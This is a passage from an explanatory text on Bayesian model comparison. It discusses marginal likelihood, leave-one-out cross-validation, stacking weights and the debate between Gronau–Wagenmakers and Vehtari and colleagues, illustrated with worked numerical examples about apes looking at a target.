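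Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, derived an equivalent result, that the log marginal likelihood can be computed from leave-one-out scores on all subsets of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explains the theorem using random splits in which the number of held-out observations is also random, and interprets it to mean that a high marginal likelihood reflects good predictions of unseen data.

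Not everyone accepts this as a recommendation. The last row of the table has no training data, so its score depends on the prior alone. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to counting such forecasts when the prior was never meant as a forecast. Someone estimating a well-measured quantity may give it a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 or of 10,000 and get practically the same posterior, but the marginal likelihood differs by a factor of about 1,000. Gelman thinks such a model can be good for learning about that quantity and predicting more data from the same experiment, but useless for predicting the results of a new experiment on a different quantity.

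Others add that the sum over every p is an odd kind of cross-validation. Statisticians normally choose what to hold out, such as one person, one school or the next year, to match the prediction task, and few tasks correspond to a mixture of all possible splits.

Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in the sum come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5 per cent of the available training data, and they suggest leaving out the terms with little training. They tested this on 100 simulated points scattered around a straight line with a slope of 0.5, to see whether the marginal likelihood would be higher for a line than for a constant.

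| Prior variance of the slope | Bayes factor for the line against the constant | Lead of the line in log score after training on at least 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 13 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1/7.3 | 2.9 |

The third column is rescaled to 100 points, so a lead of 3 corresponds to a factor of about 20. With the widest prior, the Bayes factor favors the constant, which is false, while the trained score barely changes. The trained score is the logarithm of the geometric-mean intrinsic Bayes factor, so scores from the same scheme can still be added and subtracted across hypotheses.

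Gelman is right about priors that researchers pick for convenience, but his objection is weaker against a hypothesis like Hr, which is defined entirely by its prior. If we first train H1 and Hr on data from enough apes, their forecasts become the same, and the comparison no longer tests whether experiment 1 was a good guide to experiment 2.

### Leave-one-out and true simple laws

Many statisticians prefer to use only the first row of the table, which leaves out one observation at a time. For experiment 2, multiplying the 22 leave-one-out forecasts favors H1 over H0 by 11.9 to 1, compared with a Bayes factor of 6.92. H1 does better by this measure because its forecast for each ape uses the data from the other 21, while H0's forecasts don't depend on the data.

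Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) examined what this does to a simple hypothesis that is true, in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*. One of their cases is a proportion of exactly one half with data that split exactly evenly. The apes would give these figures:

| Apes, evenly split | 22 | 220 | 2,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for H0 against H1 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 37 |
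| Leave-one-out ratio for H0 against H1 | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.72 |

The leave-one-out ratio never exceeds e, about 2.72, however many apes there are, so the weight on H0 is at most 0.731. As the sample grows, H1's forecast for each held-out ape approaches one half at the same rate as the number of forecasts grows, so the total disadvantage stays constant. The same limit holds for a normal mean that is exactly zero. For a general law such as "all ravens are black", the limit depends on the prior, even with infinite data, and with some priors each further black raven lowers the support for the law.

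Vehtari, Simpson, Gelman and colleagues (2018) replied in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*. They do not dispute the mathematics. They say that leave-one-out estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data, and that H1, with θ free and estimated at almost exactly 0.5, predicts new apes as well as H0 does. They see little difference between reporting H0 as best and reporting H1 as best with θ near one half. When two models predict about equally well, they would usually keep the more complex one because its predictions about rare events are more cautious.

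They also complain that Gronau and Wagenmakers turned the scores into weights by a method that nobody recommends. Their own method, *stacking*, chooses the mixture of models whose combined leave-one-out forecasts score best. When every observed raven is black, stacking gives the law a weight of 1. They admit that cross-validation has a weakness they consider more important. If the law is very nearly true, the data may contain no exceptions, and cross-validation then scores the models as if future data will contain none either. It is also poor at choosing between models whose predictions are close.

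In *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers test stacking weights on three hypotheses, that θ is below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, or above 0.75, and suppose that 10 of 20 observations are successes. Bayes' rule gives the middle hypothesis a probability of 0.99. Stacking gives it a weight of 0 and the other two a half each, because mixing one forecast that is too low with one that is too high comes slightly closer to 50 per cent than the middle hypothesis does alone. The mixture is an excellent forecast, but its weights favour the two hypotheses that the data count against. They also ask whether two white swans should be enough to give "all swans are white" a weight of 1.

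On priors, they point out that defenders of cross-validation are happy to make forecasts from a posterior, and that a prior may itself be the posterior from earlier data. The ape example supports this point, since Hr is such a prior. They regard it as useful information when reasonable priors lead to different conclusions.

Vehtari and colleagues want to know which fitted model to use for predicting the next observation, whereas Gronau and Wagenmakers want to know which theory the existing observations support. A scientist deciding whether apes look at random needs to answer the second question, and leave-one-out cross-validation cannot strongly support the random account even when it is true.

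### Forecasting after training

In machine learning, people use the marginal likelihood to predict which model will perform best after training. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) argues that it is only "peripherally related" to that question. For trained neural networks of different designs, the marginal likelihood can even be negatively correlated with performance on new data. A conditional version, which scores a model only after it has seen part of the data, tracks performance better.

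The earlier example in which exactly 60 per cent of apes look at the target shows how this can happen. The Bayes factor favours H0 over H1 until there are more than 100 apes, but it stops moving towards H0 at around 20. From then on, H1, updated on the data so far, predicts the next look better on average than H0, which always gives a probability of one half. The Bayes factor still favours H0 because it reflects predictions for all the apes, including H1's poor early ones. After 50 apes, H1 is therefore the better choice for predicting the 51st, even though H0 predicted the first 50 better overall, by about 2 to 1.

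Using cross-validation to settle such questions brings its own problems. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari, 2025) uses real data sets to illustrate three situations that can make the estimated uncertainty of a leave-one-out comparison unreliable: models with very similar predictions, models that describe the data badly, and small samples. Experiment 2 falls into the third category because it has only 22 looks.

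### When every hypothesis is false

Statisticians call a comparison *M-closed* if one of the models is true and *M-open* if none is. Vehtari and colleagues think that real comparisons are almost always M-open, and that the case for posterior probabilities of models is weaker when they are. As data accumulate, those probabilities still converge on the model whose forecasts are closest to the truth on the logarithmic scale, even though that model is false.

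Suppose that the only two hypotheses are θ = 0.5 and θ = 2/3, and that 110 of 200 apes (55 per cent) look at the target. The Bayes factor for θ = 0.5 over θ = 2/3 is 127, so with even prior odds the posterior probability of θ = 0.5 is 0.992. Yet neither hypothesis fits especially well. The data favour θ = 0.55, which was not considered, over θ = 0.5 by a Bayes factor of 2.7.

The number 0.992 cannot then be the probability that θ is exactly one half. Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that it never was, because every prior probability is conditional on background knowledge that picks out a few models worth comparing, and Bayes' rule gives only their plausibility relative to one another. They add that probabilities of parameter values are conditional in the same way. If it were meaningless to assign probabilities to models because they are false, it would be equally meaningless to assign probabilities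 to values of θ within a false model, which the critics routinely do.

The Bayes factor itself needs no such correction, because the 200 looks are still 127 times as probable under θ = 0.5 as under θ = 2/3. But the better of two false hypotheses is not always the best basis for a forecast. Stacking would give θ = 0.5 a weight of 0.7 and θ = 2/3 a weight of 0.3, and so predict that 55 per cent of further apes will look at the target. Weighting the hypotheses by their posterior probabilities predicts 50.1 per cent. Stacking makes the better forecast here, but its weight of 0.3 is not evidence for θ = 2/3, which predicted the 200 looks far worse than θ = 0.5 did.

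A false assumption that all the hypotheses share is harder to notice. In the coin-flipping study, allowing the bias to vary between people reduced the Bayes factor for a same-side bias from 1.76 × 10^17 to 2,359. No choice of prior for the average bias would have corrected the larger figure.
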